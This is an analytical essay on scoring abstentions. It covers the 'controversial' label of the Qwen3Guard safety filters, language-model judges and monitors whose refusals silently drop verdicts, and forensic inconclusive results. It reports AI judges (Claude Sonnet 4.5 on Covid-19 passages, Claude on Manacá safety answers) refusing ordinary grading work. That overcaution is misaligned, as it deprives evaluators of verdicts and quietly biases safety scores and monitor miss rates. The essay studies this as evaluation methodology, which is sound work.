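The published average for Qwen3Guard-8B is 90.0 because the Qwen Team uses the better mode's score on each benchmark, which it discloses in a note under the table. With either mode fixed throughout, the average is more than 3.5 points lower and slightly below PolyGuard's. The smallest Qwen3Guard model, with 0.6 billion parameters, has a published average of 88.1, also above PolyGuard's. Its fixed-mode averages are 84.7 and 84.6, below those of both PolyGuard and WildGuard-7B (85.8), an older two-label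 filter.

The team also trained a version of its 4-billion-parameter model without the third label. That version averages 85.8 on the same seven benchmarks. A version with the label averages 85.6 in strict mode, 85.1 in loose mode and 89.4 with the better mode chosen for each benchmark. So on English prompts, the label alone did not raise the average, and the whole gain came from switching modes between benchmarks.

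The choice of mode matters much less when the filter judges a chatbot's responses. On seven English response benchmarks, Qwen3Guard-8B averages 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode. The best earlier filter averages 79.9, so Qwen3Guard-8B's lead on these benchmarks doesn't depend on best-mode scoring.

### Why the better mode changes with the data

Strict mode is 15.4 points better on Aegis, and loose mode is 13.9 points better on ToxicChat. The Qwen Team argues that these benchmarks reflect different policies. Some benchmark designers let borderline prompts through, trusting the chatbot to answer them safely, while others want risky prompts blocked before they reach the chatbot. On this view, testing a filter in a single mode would penalize it for following a different policy from the benchmark's, and a real operator would choose the mode that fits its own policy. WildGuard-7B, which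 has only two labels, also scores differently across benchmarks, with 89.4 on Aegis and 72.1 on OpenAI Moderation.

The published scores offer some support for this. Algebraically, strict F1 always lies between loose F1 and twice the share of "controversial" inputs that are harmful. On ToxicChat, strict F1 is 68.9%, lower than loose F1, so less than 34.5% of the "controversial" prompts were harmful according to the answer key. On Aegis, strict F1 is 91.4%, higher than loose F1, so more than 45.7% were. The filter's "controversial" label is therefore stronger evidence of harm on Aegis than on ToxicChat.

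But that share also depends on how common harmful prompts are, so a difference in policy isn't the only possible cause. Suppose a filter labels 60% of harmful prompts "unsafe" and 30% "controversial", and labels 1% of harmless prompts "unsafe" and 5% "controversial". If half of all prompts are harmful, its F1 is 91.8% in strict mode and 74.5% in loose mode. If only 5% are harmful, its F1 is 59.2% in strict mode and 67.0% in loose mode. The mode with the higher F1 changes even though the policy and the filter's behaviour on each true class stay the same, so F1 scores alone can't show whether the cause is policy or the share of harmful prompts.

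The main objection to best-mode scoring is that it uses the correct labels to choose the mode, whereas the operator of a deployed filter must choose before knowing them. An operator with one policy and a labelled sample of its own traffic can largely meet this objection. With only two modes to compare, a fairly small sample should be enough to find the better one when they differ by 14 points. An operator whose traffic combines sources like ToxicChat and Aegis can't meet the objection unless it can tell which source each prompt comes from. The Qwen Team also had to fix a rule in advance when it used Qwen3Guard to train a chatbot to be safer. In its simplest reward scheme, it counted "controversial" replies as not safe.

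Best-mode scoring is also unfair to two-label filters that could be adjusted in other ways. PolyGuard can output the probability that a prompt is harmful, so an evaluator could pick its best threshold for each benchmark too. Tuning the threshold might not remove the whole disadvantage, though. *FlexGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter that outputs a risk score from 0 to 100, found that existing filters got substantially worse when the required strictness changed, even with thresholds tuned for each level.

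### How later papers score these filters

Some developers have kept the best-mode practice. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) present a chip for small language models and a three-label filter to run on it. In their November 2026 comparison, they use the better mode's score on each benchmark, citing Qwen3Guard's example. On English prompts, their 4-billion-parameter filter averages 88.9, and the Qwen3Guard model of the same size averages 89.9. Llama Guard 4, Meta's two-label filter, averages 75.8. It had no second mode to choose from, but that is probably not the main reason for a gap of 13 points.

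The false alarm rates in the same comparison are harder to interpret because Manohararajah and Thangarasa do not state which mode they come from. On PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the new filter flags 9.8% and the similarly sized Qwen3Guard flags 23.8%. If these rates count only "unsafe" as a flag, they come from loose mode, but many of the F1 scores beside them may come from strict mode, and no single setting of the filter would then produce both.

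Other papers report the two modes separately. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces another filter, Qwen3Guard-8B averages 78.1 in loose mode and 77.7 in strict mode on ten sets of prompts, below PolyGuard's 79.4. Taking the better mode for each set would have raised its average to 81.9, above PolyGuard's. An operator could also easily pick the wrong mode. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic text, strict mode scores far higher on prompts (84.8 against 48.9), but loose mode scores higher on responses (87.1 against 78.9).

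*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) also reports both modes. On four text tasks, Qwen3Guard-8B averages 82.5 in loose mode and 81.1 in strict mode, while the paper's own 8-billion-parameter filter averages 83.7. Using Qwen3Guard's better mode on each task would have raised its average to 84.2 and put it in first place. The paper's filter produces a continuous risk score, and its threshold is set for each benchmark on validation data, using the benchmark's own validation set where one exists. This is a fair compromise, since an operator could do the same before deployment, but the comparison would be fairer if Qwen3Guard's mode were chosen the same way.

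### Estimating whether each verdict is right

Reducing three labels to two gives every input a verdict, but the operator can't tell which verdicts to distrust. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) adds a second model that receives the input and the filter's verdict and estimates the probability that the verdict is right. The operator can then abstain whenever the estimate is low. The method is meant for operators who can't check verdicts by hand because they have promised customers that no human will read their inputs.

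The researchers used 13 public data sets covering harmful requests, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and malicious instructions hidden in documents. They trained the second model on 12 of these and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each data set. The three filters they tested were right on 58% to 69% of inputs on average. At an error rate of 10% or less, the best version of the second model for each filter kept between 23.8% and 36.1% of verdicts. The highest share was for Qwen3Guard-8B, and it rose to about 60% when the researchers allowed 20% error.

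So an operator who wanted 90% of the remaining verdicts to be right would have to discard almost two thirds of all verdicts. Even then, the error rate on a new source of traffic may exceed 10%. That figure was observed across all 13 data sets pooled, so error could be much higher in some of them, and the larger ones, with 6,000 examples each, count far more than HarmBench, with 400. Faulkner and colleagues also found that the estimated probabilities were poorly calibrated, differing from actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average even in the best case. They therefore recommend the method for ranking verdicts and deciding when to abstain, but warn against using it to estimate a filter's overall accuracy.

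The paper treats Qwen3Guard's output as a two-way decision without explaining how it counted "controversial". In its tests, the filter missed 46% of harmful inputs and wrongly flagged 7% of harmless ones. Counting "controversial" as "safe" would increase misses and reduce false flags, so some of the errors that the second model learned to find may come from how that label was counted.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) uses a similar estimate to reverse doubtful verdicts instead of withholding them. The method estimates whether a verdict conflicts with the operator's written policy. It addresses the problem behind the "controversial" label more directly, but needs access to the filter's internal state.

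### How often does the third label occur?

No developer appears to publish how often its filter uses the third label in each language or data set. The closest figures come from an outside test in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026). It ran the smallest Qwen3Guard model on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. In ten languages, the model labelled 40% to 50% of these sentences "unsafe", and 78% to 85% either "unsafe" or "controversial", its third label.

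In Hindi written in Latin script, the filter's false alarm rate was 22.7% in loose mode and 68% in strict mode, so it labelled about 45% of the harmless sentences "controversial". Excluding those sentences, the false alarm rate was 41.5%. The harmless sentences are deliberately difficult, so the rates in ordinary traffic should be much lower. Sabadin and colleagues report only loose-mode results for hateful sentences without slurs or explicit insults, and the filter missed 72.1% of these in Hindi. Any number of the missed sentences could have been labelled "controversial", so the strict-mode miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 72.1%.

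*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, publishes a table of "ambiguous" rates by model and language, with values as high as 53.8% for a Qwen model in Odia. These rates come from a judge's labels for chatbot replies, so they don't measure how often a filter uses its own third label. But the table does show that such a breakdown is easy to provide.

For Qwen3Guard, the published F1 scores narrow down the missing rates. An F1 score of F requires a recall of at least F/(2 − F), which is the recall if there are no false alarms. If S is the strict score and L the loose score, the share of harmful prompts labelled "controversial" must lie between

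$$\frac{S}{2-S} - \frac{L}{2-L} \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - \frac{L}{2-L}.$$

The next table applies this to Qwen3Guard-8B's scores on RTP-LX prompts.

| Language | Strict F1 | Loose F1 | Harmful prompts labelled "controversial" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 88.9 | 77.4 | 17% to 37% |
| English | 92.1 | 74.8 | 26% to 40% |
| Chinese | 90.6 | 62.4 | 37% to 55% |
| Arabic | 88.4 | 43.5 | 51% to 72% |

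The filter gives a definite verdict on at most 49% of harmful prompts in Arabic and at least 60% in English. Native speakers translated and adapted the RTP-LX prompts, so much of the content should be similar across languages. If the "controversial" label depended only on content and policy, we would expect the rates to be closer. The gap suggests that the filter often labels Arabic prompts "controversial" because it has difficulty with the language, although cultural differences in the adapted prompts could explain some of the gap.

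These scores are not enough to calculate the selective miss rate, which treats "controversial" as an abstention. The rate could be anywhere from 0% to 43% in Arabic and from 0% to 24% in Spanish, so we can't tell in which language the definite verdicts are more reliable. We also can't tell how many harmless prompts an operator would send to human reviewers if it sent them everything labeled "controversial". The six counts for each language would be enough to calculate both. A developer could instead publish precision and recall in both modes and the numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, since readers can calculate the six counts from those.

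## Benchmarks in which language-model judges and monitors decline to answer

Developers train safety filters such as Qwen3Guard to label every input, even if the label is "controversial". General-purpose language models, by contrast, may return no verdict when evaluators use them as judges, which grade other models' answers, or as monitors, which read transcripts and report misconduct. The software that collects the verdicts may not detect that one is missing.

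### How a verdict gets lost

A program sends the model some text and an instruction such as "Answer YES or NO only", then searches the reply for a permitted label. Sometimes the model declines, or the provider's filter stops the reply. *JudgeSense*, a benchmark of judges' consistency by Bellibatlu and colleagues, treats both as refusals and identifies them by a code that the provider attaches to the reply, which is usually empty. The codes differ between providers, so a program that checks for only one of them would report no refusals for judges from the others. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* notes that Anthropic's interface returns a refusal as a successful response. Software that checks only for errors will therefore miss it.

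A judge can also complete its reply without giving a readable label. In *JudgeSense*, some judges answered "UNCLEAR", which was not an option, and the benchmark counted this as malformed output. A judge may also start with an explanation and reach the token limit, the maximum length of a reply, before giving a verdict. To reduce this risk, Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed every judge 1,024 tokens, although the answer should be only one word or digit.

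Refusals concentrate on sensitive material because the request has to include the text under review. A monitor meant to recognise instructions for making a weapon receives those instructions in its prompt, where they can trigger the model's safety training or the provider's filter. These refusals mostly remove inputs that are actually harmful, so they distort the miss rate more than the false alarm rate. In deployment, a program that raises an alarm only when the monitor answers "harmful" will treat a refusal the same as "harmless".

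### Refusals on medical passages

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges on 880 items. The judges decided whether statements were true, rated the coherence of summaries, and chose the more relevant of two passages or the better of two answers. Each item came with two instructions that asked for the same thing in different words. The benchmark measures how often a judge's verdicts agree under the two wordings, so a judge that always gives the same wrong verdict under both scores 100%.

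The relevance task uses passages from a collection of documents about Covid-19. On this task, 23 of the 25 judges refused nothing. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% of calls and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7%, although Sonnet refused nothing on the other three tasks. (Its run on one of those stopped early because the researchers' API credit ran out.)

Malformed output was more widespread. Sonnet produced it on 22.4% of the relevance calls it didn't refuse, a Gemma 4 model on 9.2% of relevance calls, and a Qwen3.8 model on 11.4% of factuality calls. An appendix breaks down 1,000 of Sonnet's relevance calls into 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed replies. A program that counted refusals as malformed replies would report that Sonnet broke the required format 41.7% of the time. Someone might then try to fix the formatting instructions, even though most of the failures were refusals.

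Sonnet refused at least one call in 130 of the 500 pairs, which leaves worst-case bounds of 48.6% and 74.6% on its agreement between wordings. It refused 249 calls in total, so it must have refused both wordings in 119 pairs and only one in the other 11. The refusals therefore seem to depend almost entirely on the passage rather than on how the question is phrased.

Even this range is arguably too narrow, because it treats only refusals as missing. Bellibatlu and colleagues count a malformed reply as a disagreement because the judge completed a response. Sonnet's replies were malformed on 32.7% of the calls it attempted under one wording and 12.2% under the other. At these rates, malformed replies would account for nearly all of the roughly 127 disagreements behind the upper bound. Treating them as missing too would raise the upper bound to almost 100% and make the range about 50 points wide.

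Another comparison of the three Claude judges covered only the 187 of 250 relevance items that all three had answered under both wordings. Rewording the question there lowered no judge's agreement by more than 0.8 points. This compares the judges fairly, but it excludes the quarter of the items that the most cautious judge declined to answer, so it is of little use to an operator who needs a judge for that kind of material.

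### A safety score based on four items

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* compares six Portuguese-speaking models on open-ended questions in nine categories, with Claude scoring each answer from 1 to 10. Claude would not score answers to two of the six safety questions, whichever model had written them. The evaluation program averaged the remaining scores, so each model's safety score was based on only four answers, and nothing in the report showed this. When the researchers searched their older reports, they found the same refusals, long unnoticed, in all eight that had used this test.

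On the four scored questions, the paper's model averaged 9.00 and a rival, Tucano2-qwen, averaged 9.75. If the two missing scores could be anything from 1 to 10, the six-question average is between 6.3 and 9.3 for the paper's model and between 6.8 and 9.8 for the rival, so the rival could be anywhere from 3.5 points ahead to 2.5 points behind. In a separate test of 218 harmful requests, which used a simple text-matching rule instead of a judge, the paper's model refused 97.2% and the rival 70.6%. The two tests measure different things, reply quality and refusal frequency, but the four scores clearly don't show that the rival is safer.

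In this case, only one of the two conditions for correcting an error rate holds. The scores are missing at random given the question, because Claude refused regardless of the answer. But positivity fails because those two questions never receive a score, so reweighting the other four can't show how the models handle them.

### Allowing the judge to answer "N/A"

Some judges give a verdict when they should abstain. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested judges that score answers to questions about images. They removed or swapped parts of the input and checked whether the score fell as it should. The most extreme condition blanked out both the question and the image, so the judge received only an answer. Their measure is the fall in score as a share of the largest possible fall, so 1 means the judge always dropped to the minimum score and 0 means it never lowered its score.

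Lee and colleagues repeated the test on three judges with "N/A" as a permitted answer, because critics might object that these inputs are impossible to judge and that a judge forced to give a number has no good option. They left the "N/A" answers out of the results. The table shows the condition with both question and image blanked out. The last column is a recalculation that treats each "N/A" as a full drop in score.

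| Judge | Answered "N/A" | Number required | "N/A" left out | "N/A" as full drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.3% | 0.337 | 0.148 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.6% | 0.410 | 0.117 | 0.96 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 20.1% | 0.420 | 0.238 | 0.39 |

When "N/A" responses are excluded, Qwen3-VL looks like the worst of the three judges, even though it answered "N/A" most often. Its score of 0.117 is based only on the 4.4% of inputs where it gave another response, which is around nine inputs if the benchmark's nine conditions are about equally large. If "N/A" counts as correct, which seems reasonable when the question is not visible to the judge, Qwen3-VL ranks first and LLaVA-Critic last.

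Lee and colleagues describe the effect of the "N/A" option as marginal because the overall scores fell by only 0.02 to 0.05. But the overall score is an average over nine conditions, and in four of them the judges almost never used the option. Lee and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that two of the judges handle the blanked-out inputs to some extent when they can abstain.

Language-model judges are much less willing to abstain on the grounds that they lack expertise. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and nine language models graded 19,000 short answers as correct or incorrect, with the option to abstain. The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of answers overall,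 and two of the strongest never abstained. The two models that abstained most agreed least with the physicians.

A missing verdict from a language-model judge is therefore often weak evidence that the judge was uncertain. The judges in this study mostly gave a verdict regardless of the question's difficulty, while in the two cases above Sonnet and Claude refused particular material.

### How benchmarks count missing verdicts

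*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether 20 language models recognise unanswerable questions, and uses a small Llama model to judge the accuracy of their answers to answerable ones. It excludes an answer from the accuracy figure if the judge replies with anything except "correct" or "incorrect". For mathematics and science questions, the prompt was changed to reduce invalid replies, and tells the judge to output "incorrect" in unclear cases. An unclear case could therefore be excluded from the accuracy figure for one data set but counted as an error in another.

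*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats abstention as the correct answer in some cases. AI agents search hospital records to answer questions such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. The possible verdicts are yes, no, and two kinds of "indeterminate", one for missing data and one for medical ambiguity. An agent is wrong if it answers "indeterminate" when the record supports a definite verdict, or if it guesses a definite verdict when the record doesn't support one. All 16 systems guessed on indeterminate cases at a higher rate than they abstained on clear ones. Runs that end without a report are a separate kind of failure, and the researchers exclude them when comparing accuracy with a stricter score that also penalises forbidden shortcuts.

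Leaving missing verdicts out instead of counting them as wrong can change which system wins. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers from each of two systems.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Judged right | 760 | 680 |
| Judged wrong | 190 | 120 |
| No verdict | 50 | 200 |
| Accuracy, missing verdicts left out | 80% | 85% |
| Accuracy, missing verdicts wrong | 76% | 68% |

System Y might get fewer verdicts than X because it answers sensitive questions in detail and the judge refuses to grade those answers, while X gives short, bland replies. If the same share of ungraded answers is correct in both systems, Y is better as long as that share is above 53%. Since 85% of Y's graded answers are correct, Y is probably better, unless the ungraded questions are much harder.

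Counting a missing verdict as wrong makes sense when the system under test caused it, as when a clinical agent never files its report. When the judge refuses, the same rule penalises the system for a fault in the evaluation, and the penalty is largest for systems whose answers most often trigger a refusal. Leaving these verdicts out avoids the penalty but scores systems on different questions. I am therefore wary of a leaderboard that applies either rule without reporting the number of missing verdicts.

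### Recovering the missing verdicts

The easiest remedy is to publish the number of verdicts, refusals and malformed replies for each source and each system. *Manacá* now prints the number of scored answers beside every average and lists the judge's refusals. Readers can then calculate bounds themselves, but the counts don't narrow those bounds.

Retrying the call should help with server faults and some malformed or truncated replies, but it is unlikely to help much with refusals that depend on the content. Sonnet refused both wordings in 119 of the 130 affected pairs, so a reworded second attempt would have recovered at most 11. An evaluator who rewords the prompt only for refused items is also, in effect, grading them by a different standard. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* cites an experiment by Zhang in which the choice of prompt for a safety judge moved the measured rate of harmful responses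 by up to 24.2 percentage points.

Forcing the judge to choose from a fixed list of labels, as Philipp and colleagues did, prevents most malformed output. The list should include an option to abstain, since otherwise a judge that would have answered "UNCLEAR" has to guess.

Another remedy is to send refused items to a second judge, which is often easy to find. In *JudgeSense*, the most accurate judge on the medical passages, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was right 89.9% of the time and refused nothing. But judges differ in strictness. In the example above, the second judge would grade 20% of Y's answers but only 5% of X's. If its pass rate on those answers is 10 percentage points higher than the first judge's would have been, Y's overall pass rate rises by 2 points and X's by 0.5.

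The second judge may also favour models from its own family. Philipp and colleagues found that four of five models rated their own answers more favourably than models from other families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. Adding more judges also provides less evidence than adding the same number of independent ones would. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli that nine frontier judges from seven families provide only about two votes' worth of independent information.

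It is better to have the second judge grade every item. The same standard then applies to both systems, and the evaluator can check how often the two judges agree on the items both accepted. High agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that the second judge is accurate on the refused items.

The operator of a monitor might skip the second judge and treat every refusal as an alarm. This would flag any harmful input the monitor refused, but it could also cause many false alarms on harmless ones. A monitor that refused as often as Sonnet did on the Covid-19 passages would raise an alarm on about a quarter of ordinary medical text.

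Human labels on a random sample of the refused items give the most direct evidence. Suppose people grade 50 of Y's 200 ungraded answers and find 40 right. Y's estimated accuracy is then 68% + 20% × 80% = 84%, give or take about two points. X can't exceed 81% even if all 50 of its ungraded answers were right, so 50 labels are enough to put Y ahead. This assumes the judge's other verdicts are correct. To check those, people would have to grade a sample of them too. In a small benchmark, people can grade every refused item. The *Manacá* comparison had two refused questions and six models, so one person could have graded all twelve answers.

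Material that the judge refused may be disturbing for human graders to read or require expertise to grade. Experts also disagree and abstain. Philipp and colleagues could not establish a consensus among their physicians for 2.0% of the answers, even after an additional physician had reviewed the disputed ones. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, three language models produced the reference verdicts by majority, and clinicians decided only the 11 cases out of 750 on which all three differed. This keeps the clinicians' workload small, but in another 183 cases one model's verdict differed from the other two and the majority verdict stood without a clinician's decision.

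## Studies of forensic examiners with known answers

Forensic examiners routinely abstain. An examiner who compares a fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's can answer "identification" (same source), "exclusion" (different sources) or "inconclusive". Nobody knows the true source in casework, so in 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) recommended *black-box studies*, in which researchers give examiners pairs of prints or bullets whose sources the researchers know, and record only the examiners' conclusions. These studies yield the same six counts as a test of a safety filter. Two of the largest also released each examiner's answer to each item, which shows who abstained on what.

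Under *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, judges consider a technique's "known or potential" error rate when deciding whether to admit expert testimony. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2022) reports that when someone challenges that rate, judges find it low enough in the vast majority of cases. Most of the published rates count inconclusives as correct. According to court testimony cited in the paper, a proficiency-testing company counted them as errors until about 1998, and apparently changed this practice partly because error rates for firearms were high.

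Lawyers now argue about the practice too. An *Amicus Curiae Brief* (2025) in an Iowa appeal cites *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis* (Dorfman and Valliant, 2022), which criticizes the published rates. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's report (2024) on a complaint about a 1995 conviction attaches *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024), by scientists at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

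### Fingerprints and bullets

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, gave each of 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744 pairs. They chose difficult pairs, and for the pairs from different fingers they searched a national database for prints that looked alike. Each examiner first decided whether the crime-scene print was good enough to use, and compared it with the second print only if it was. This table condenses the full results, which Hendricks and Neumann (2019) reproduce in *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies*.

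| | Same finger | Different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 3,703 | 6 |
| Exclusion | 611 | 3,947 |
| Inconclusive | 3,875 | 1,032 |
| Print of no value | 3,389 | 558 |
| Total | 11,578 | 5,543 |

The FBI and the Ames Laboratory, a US government research laboratory, ran the bullet study. The 173 examiners compared bullets from three makes of gun and one brand of ammunition, and most made 15 or 30 comparisons. About two thirds of the comparisons involved different guns. A false positive here, or false alarm, is an identification of two bullets from different guns, and a false negative, or miss, is an exclusion of two bullets from the same gun. The study's report, *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021), estimates a false positive rate of 0.656% and a false negative rate of 2.87%. Ten examiners made all 20 false positives.

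In the study of prints, examiners failed to reach a conclusion more often on same-source pairs (63%) than on different-source pairs (29%). The imbalance was reversed in the study of bullets, at 22% of same-source pairs and 66% of different-source pairs. These figures, from Luby and Kadane, include prints of no value and bullets unsuitable for examination.

A failure to reach a conclusion is therefore evidence about the true source. It was 2.2 times as likely on prints from the same finger as on prints from different fingers, but three times as likely on bullets from different guns as on bullets from the same gun. Luby and Kadane cite a concern that prosecutors may present an inconclusive result as a sign of guilt. For bullets compared under this study's conditions, an inconclusive result is instead evidence that the bullets came from different guns.

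A plausible explanation for the fingerprint results is that examiners can sometimes exclude a finger because its overall pattern differs, but to identify one they need agreement in fine detail, which a smudged print may not preserve.

Laboratory policy explains much of the pattern for bullets. Examiners distinguish *class characteristics*, which a gun's design gives to every bullet it fires, from *individual characteristics*, the finer marks that one barrel leaves. The study's designers intended every pair to match on class characteristics, so an examiner could exclude a gun only on individual ones. The FBI policy described earlier forbids such exclusions unless the examiner has access to a similar gun, and the study supplied only bullets. FBI examiners did not take part, but Luby and Kadane think other laboratories may have the same rule. Some participants were inconclusive on every different-gun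 pair they saw, and some were never inconclusive on a same-gun pair. Participants also complained that the study kept them from following normal procedures that would have helped them reach a conclusion.

Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2020), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, reviewed several firearms studies and found large differences in inconclusive rates between regions with different norms for training and reporting. AFTE is the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners, whose scale most US examiners use. In some regions, inconclusives were notably more common on different-source pairs than on same-source pairs. CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, cites European studies as evidence that this imbalance can be solved. If it is right, the 66% reflects how American examiners are told to answer at least as much as how hard the bullets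 were to compare.

### The same answers under three conventions

The next table gives the error rates that Luby and Kadane calculate. Like the original studies, they leave out prints of no value and unsuitable bullets. For bullets, they separate examiners who made at least one exclusion based on individual characteristics from those who made none.

| Pairs | Examiners | Inconclusives left out | Inconclusives correct | Inconclusives wrong |
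|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prints, different fingers | All | 0.2% | 0.1% | 21% |
| Prints, same finger | All | 14.2% | 7.5% | 55% |
| Bullets, different guns | Made exclusions | 1.8% | 0.8% | 58% |
| Bullets, different guns | Made none | 100% | 0.4% | 100% |
| Bullets, same gun | Made exclusions | 4.6% | 3.6% | 25% |
| Bullets, same gun | Made none | 0% | 0% | 15% |

Both original studies published the rates in the fourth column, which are the lowest available for each kind of pair. Counting each inconclusive as half an error would give rates midway between those in the last two columns.

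The examiners who made no exclusions behave like the filter described earlier that either returns "harmful" or abstains. Leaving out inconclusives raises their false positive rate from 0.4% to 100% and makes their false negative rate zero, but neither figure measures how well they can tell bullets apart.

Leaving out prints of no value also makes the uncertainty look smaller. Counting those prints as abstentions widens the worst-case bounds on the false negative rate from 7.5–55% to 5.3–68%.

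The choice of convention matters less when inconclusives are less common. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, criticises a study in which handwriting examiners wrongly matched 114 of 3,713 pairs by different writers, or 3.1%. Leaving out the 547 inconclusives raises this to only 3.6%. Scorers must also decide which answers count as verdicts and which as abstentions. This study counted only definite misjudgments as errors, so a wrong "probably the same writer" did not count.

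False positives are so rare in the fingerprint and bullet studies that even a very low error rate on the inconclusive comparisons would change the result. If the fingerprint examiners had had to decide the 1,032 inconclusive different-finger pairs and had wrongly identified 1% of them, they would have added about ten false positives to the six they made. In the bullet study, wrongly identifying 1% of the roughly 1,860 inconclusives would have added about 19 false positives to the existing 20.

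This matters for casework if examiners abstain less often there than in a study. Luby and Kadane suggest that participants may have been unusually cautious because they knew that low false positive rates would help their profession. They also give the opposite argument, that examiners may take more risks in a study because no one's liberty depends on the answer. Nobody knows which effect is larger, because laboratories rarely include test items in ordinary casework without telling the examiner.

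Luby and Kadane add that a false positive rate of one in a thousand is too low to believe, since people fail about 7% of image CAPTCHAs and radiologists misdiagnose 2% to 4% of cases. I don't find this persuasive, because people who can decline the hard cases should make far fewer errors on the rest.

### Are inconclusives errors?

Dror and Scurich argued in 2020 that an inconclusive answer is an error if the evidence contained enough information for a definite one. If such answers were not counted as errors, examiners could avoid every difficult comparison without affecting their error rates. They proposed identifying the items with enough information by asking a panel of independent experts or by looking at what most participants in the study concluded.

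Weller and Morris (2020) replied that agreement among examiners is not the same as accuracy. Biedermann and Kotsoglou argued in 2021 that the true source of a bullet is a fixed fact, but that no such fact exists about which answer was "forensically correct". The objection matters in practice because, under a strict consensus rule, an examiner who correctly identified a print that most colleagues found inconclusive would be marked wrong.

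Dorfman and Valliant would prefer to use objective measurements and statistical algorithms to determine which comparisons are truly inconclusive. Until these exist, they recommend tests that examiners don't know they are taking, and say that inconclusives must count as potential errors. Counting every inconclusive as an error gives a valid upper bound on the error rate, like the 63.2% for language B, but would be far too pessimistic as an estimate.

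Arkes and Koehler took the opposite view in 2021, arguing that an inconclusive answer can't be right or wrong about the source because the examiner is only judging the evidence insufficient. They use signal detection theory, in which an examiner perceives some degree of similarity, identifies above an upper threshold, excludes below a lower one, and abstains in between. *How to make better forensic decisions* uses the same model but concludes that the inconclusive option removes the comparisons between the thresholds, where noise most limits accuracy, from the data used to validate the technique.

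Both points are correct. Arkes and Koehler's applies to selective error, and the objection to the inconclusive option applies to forced-choice error.

Hofmann and colleagues treat inconclusives differently depending on the question. Besides the usual three options, they consider counting inconclusives as exclusions, much as Qwen3Guard's loose mode counts "controversial" as "safe". Counting them this way in the fingerprint study gives a false positive rate of 0.1% and a false negative rate of 55%. Hofmann and colleagues also distinguish error rates given the true source, which they suggest for evaluating methods, from error rates given the examiner's answer, which they suggest for testimony.

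A court would like to know the second kind of rate, the share of conclusions that are wrong, but it depends on the proportion of pairs that came from the same source. In the fingerprint study, 611 of 4,558 exclusions (13.4%) were wrong, and about two thirds of the pairs were from the same finger. If only a tenth had been, and examiners had behaved the same way, about 0.8% of exclusions would have been wrong. Swofford and colleagues criticise these rates because a study's designers choose the proportion of same-source pairs arbitrarily.

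Swofford and colleagues propose separating two questions that they think the debate has confused. *Method conformance* is whether the examiner followed the procedure. An inconclusive can be inappropriate in this sense, for example if the evidence met the procedure's written criteria for an identification. *Method performance* is how well the procedure's results distinguish same-source from different-source pairs, and here an inconclusive is neither correct nor incorrect. A result can also be correct about the source but inappropriate, if the examiner ignored the criteria and was right by chance.

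Their main recommendation is to publish all six rates, because no pair of error rates can replace them. They give an example of two methods:

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 3, same source | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Method 3, different sources | 1% | 40% | 59% |
| Method 4, same source | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| Method 4, different sources | 1% | 10% | 89% |

When inconclusives count as correct, both methods have false positive and false negative rates of 1%. But Method 3 is four times as likely to return an inconclusive on different-source pairs as on same-source pairs, and the reverse is true of Method 4. The fingerprint and bullet studies show that such imbalances also occur among real examiners.

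I think Swofford and colleagues have the best answer for a juror who must decide how much weight to give an identification. The useful figure is the likelihood ratio, which Guyll and colleagues (2023) favour in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*. It is the rate at which examiners give that answer on same-source pairs divided by the rate on different-source pairs. In the fingerprint study, examiners identified 45.2% of the same-finger pairs they compared and 0.12% of the different-finger pairs, so the ratio is about 376. Leaving out inconclusives changes the percentages to 85.8% and 0.15% and raises the ratio to about 565. Neither ratio is precise, because there were only six false positives. The second is also systematically inflated, because examiners were inconclusive more often on same-finger pairs.

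The distinction between conformance and performance is harder to apply because it requires a procedure with explicit criteria, and Swofford and colleagues acknowledge that many black-box studies don't specify the methods their participants used. The bullet study included some examiners whose laboratories permit exclusions based on individual characteristics and others whose laboratories may not, so the same inconclusive answer could be appropriate for one examiner and inappropriate for another.

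### Dividing inconclusives between examiners and items

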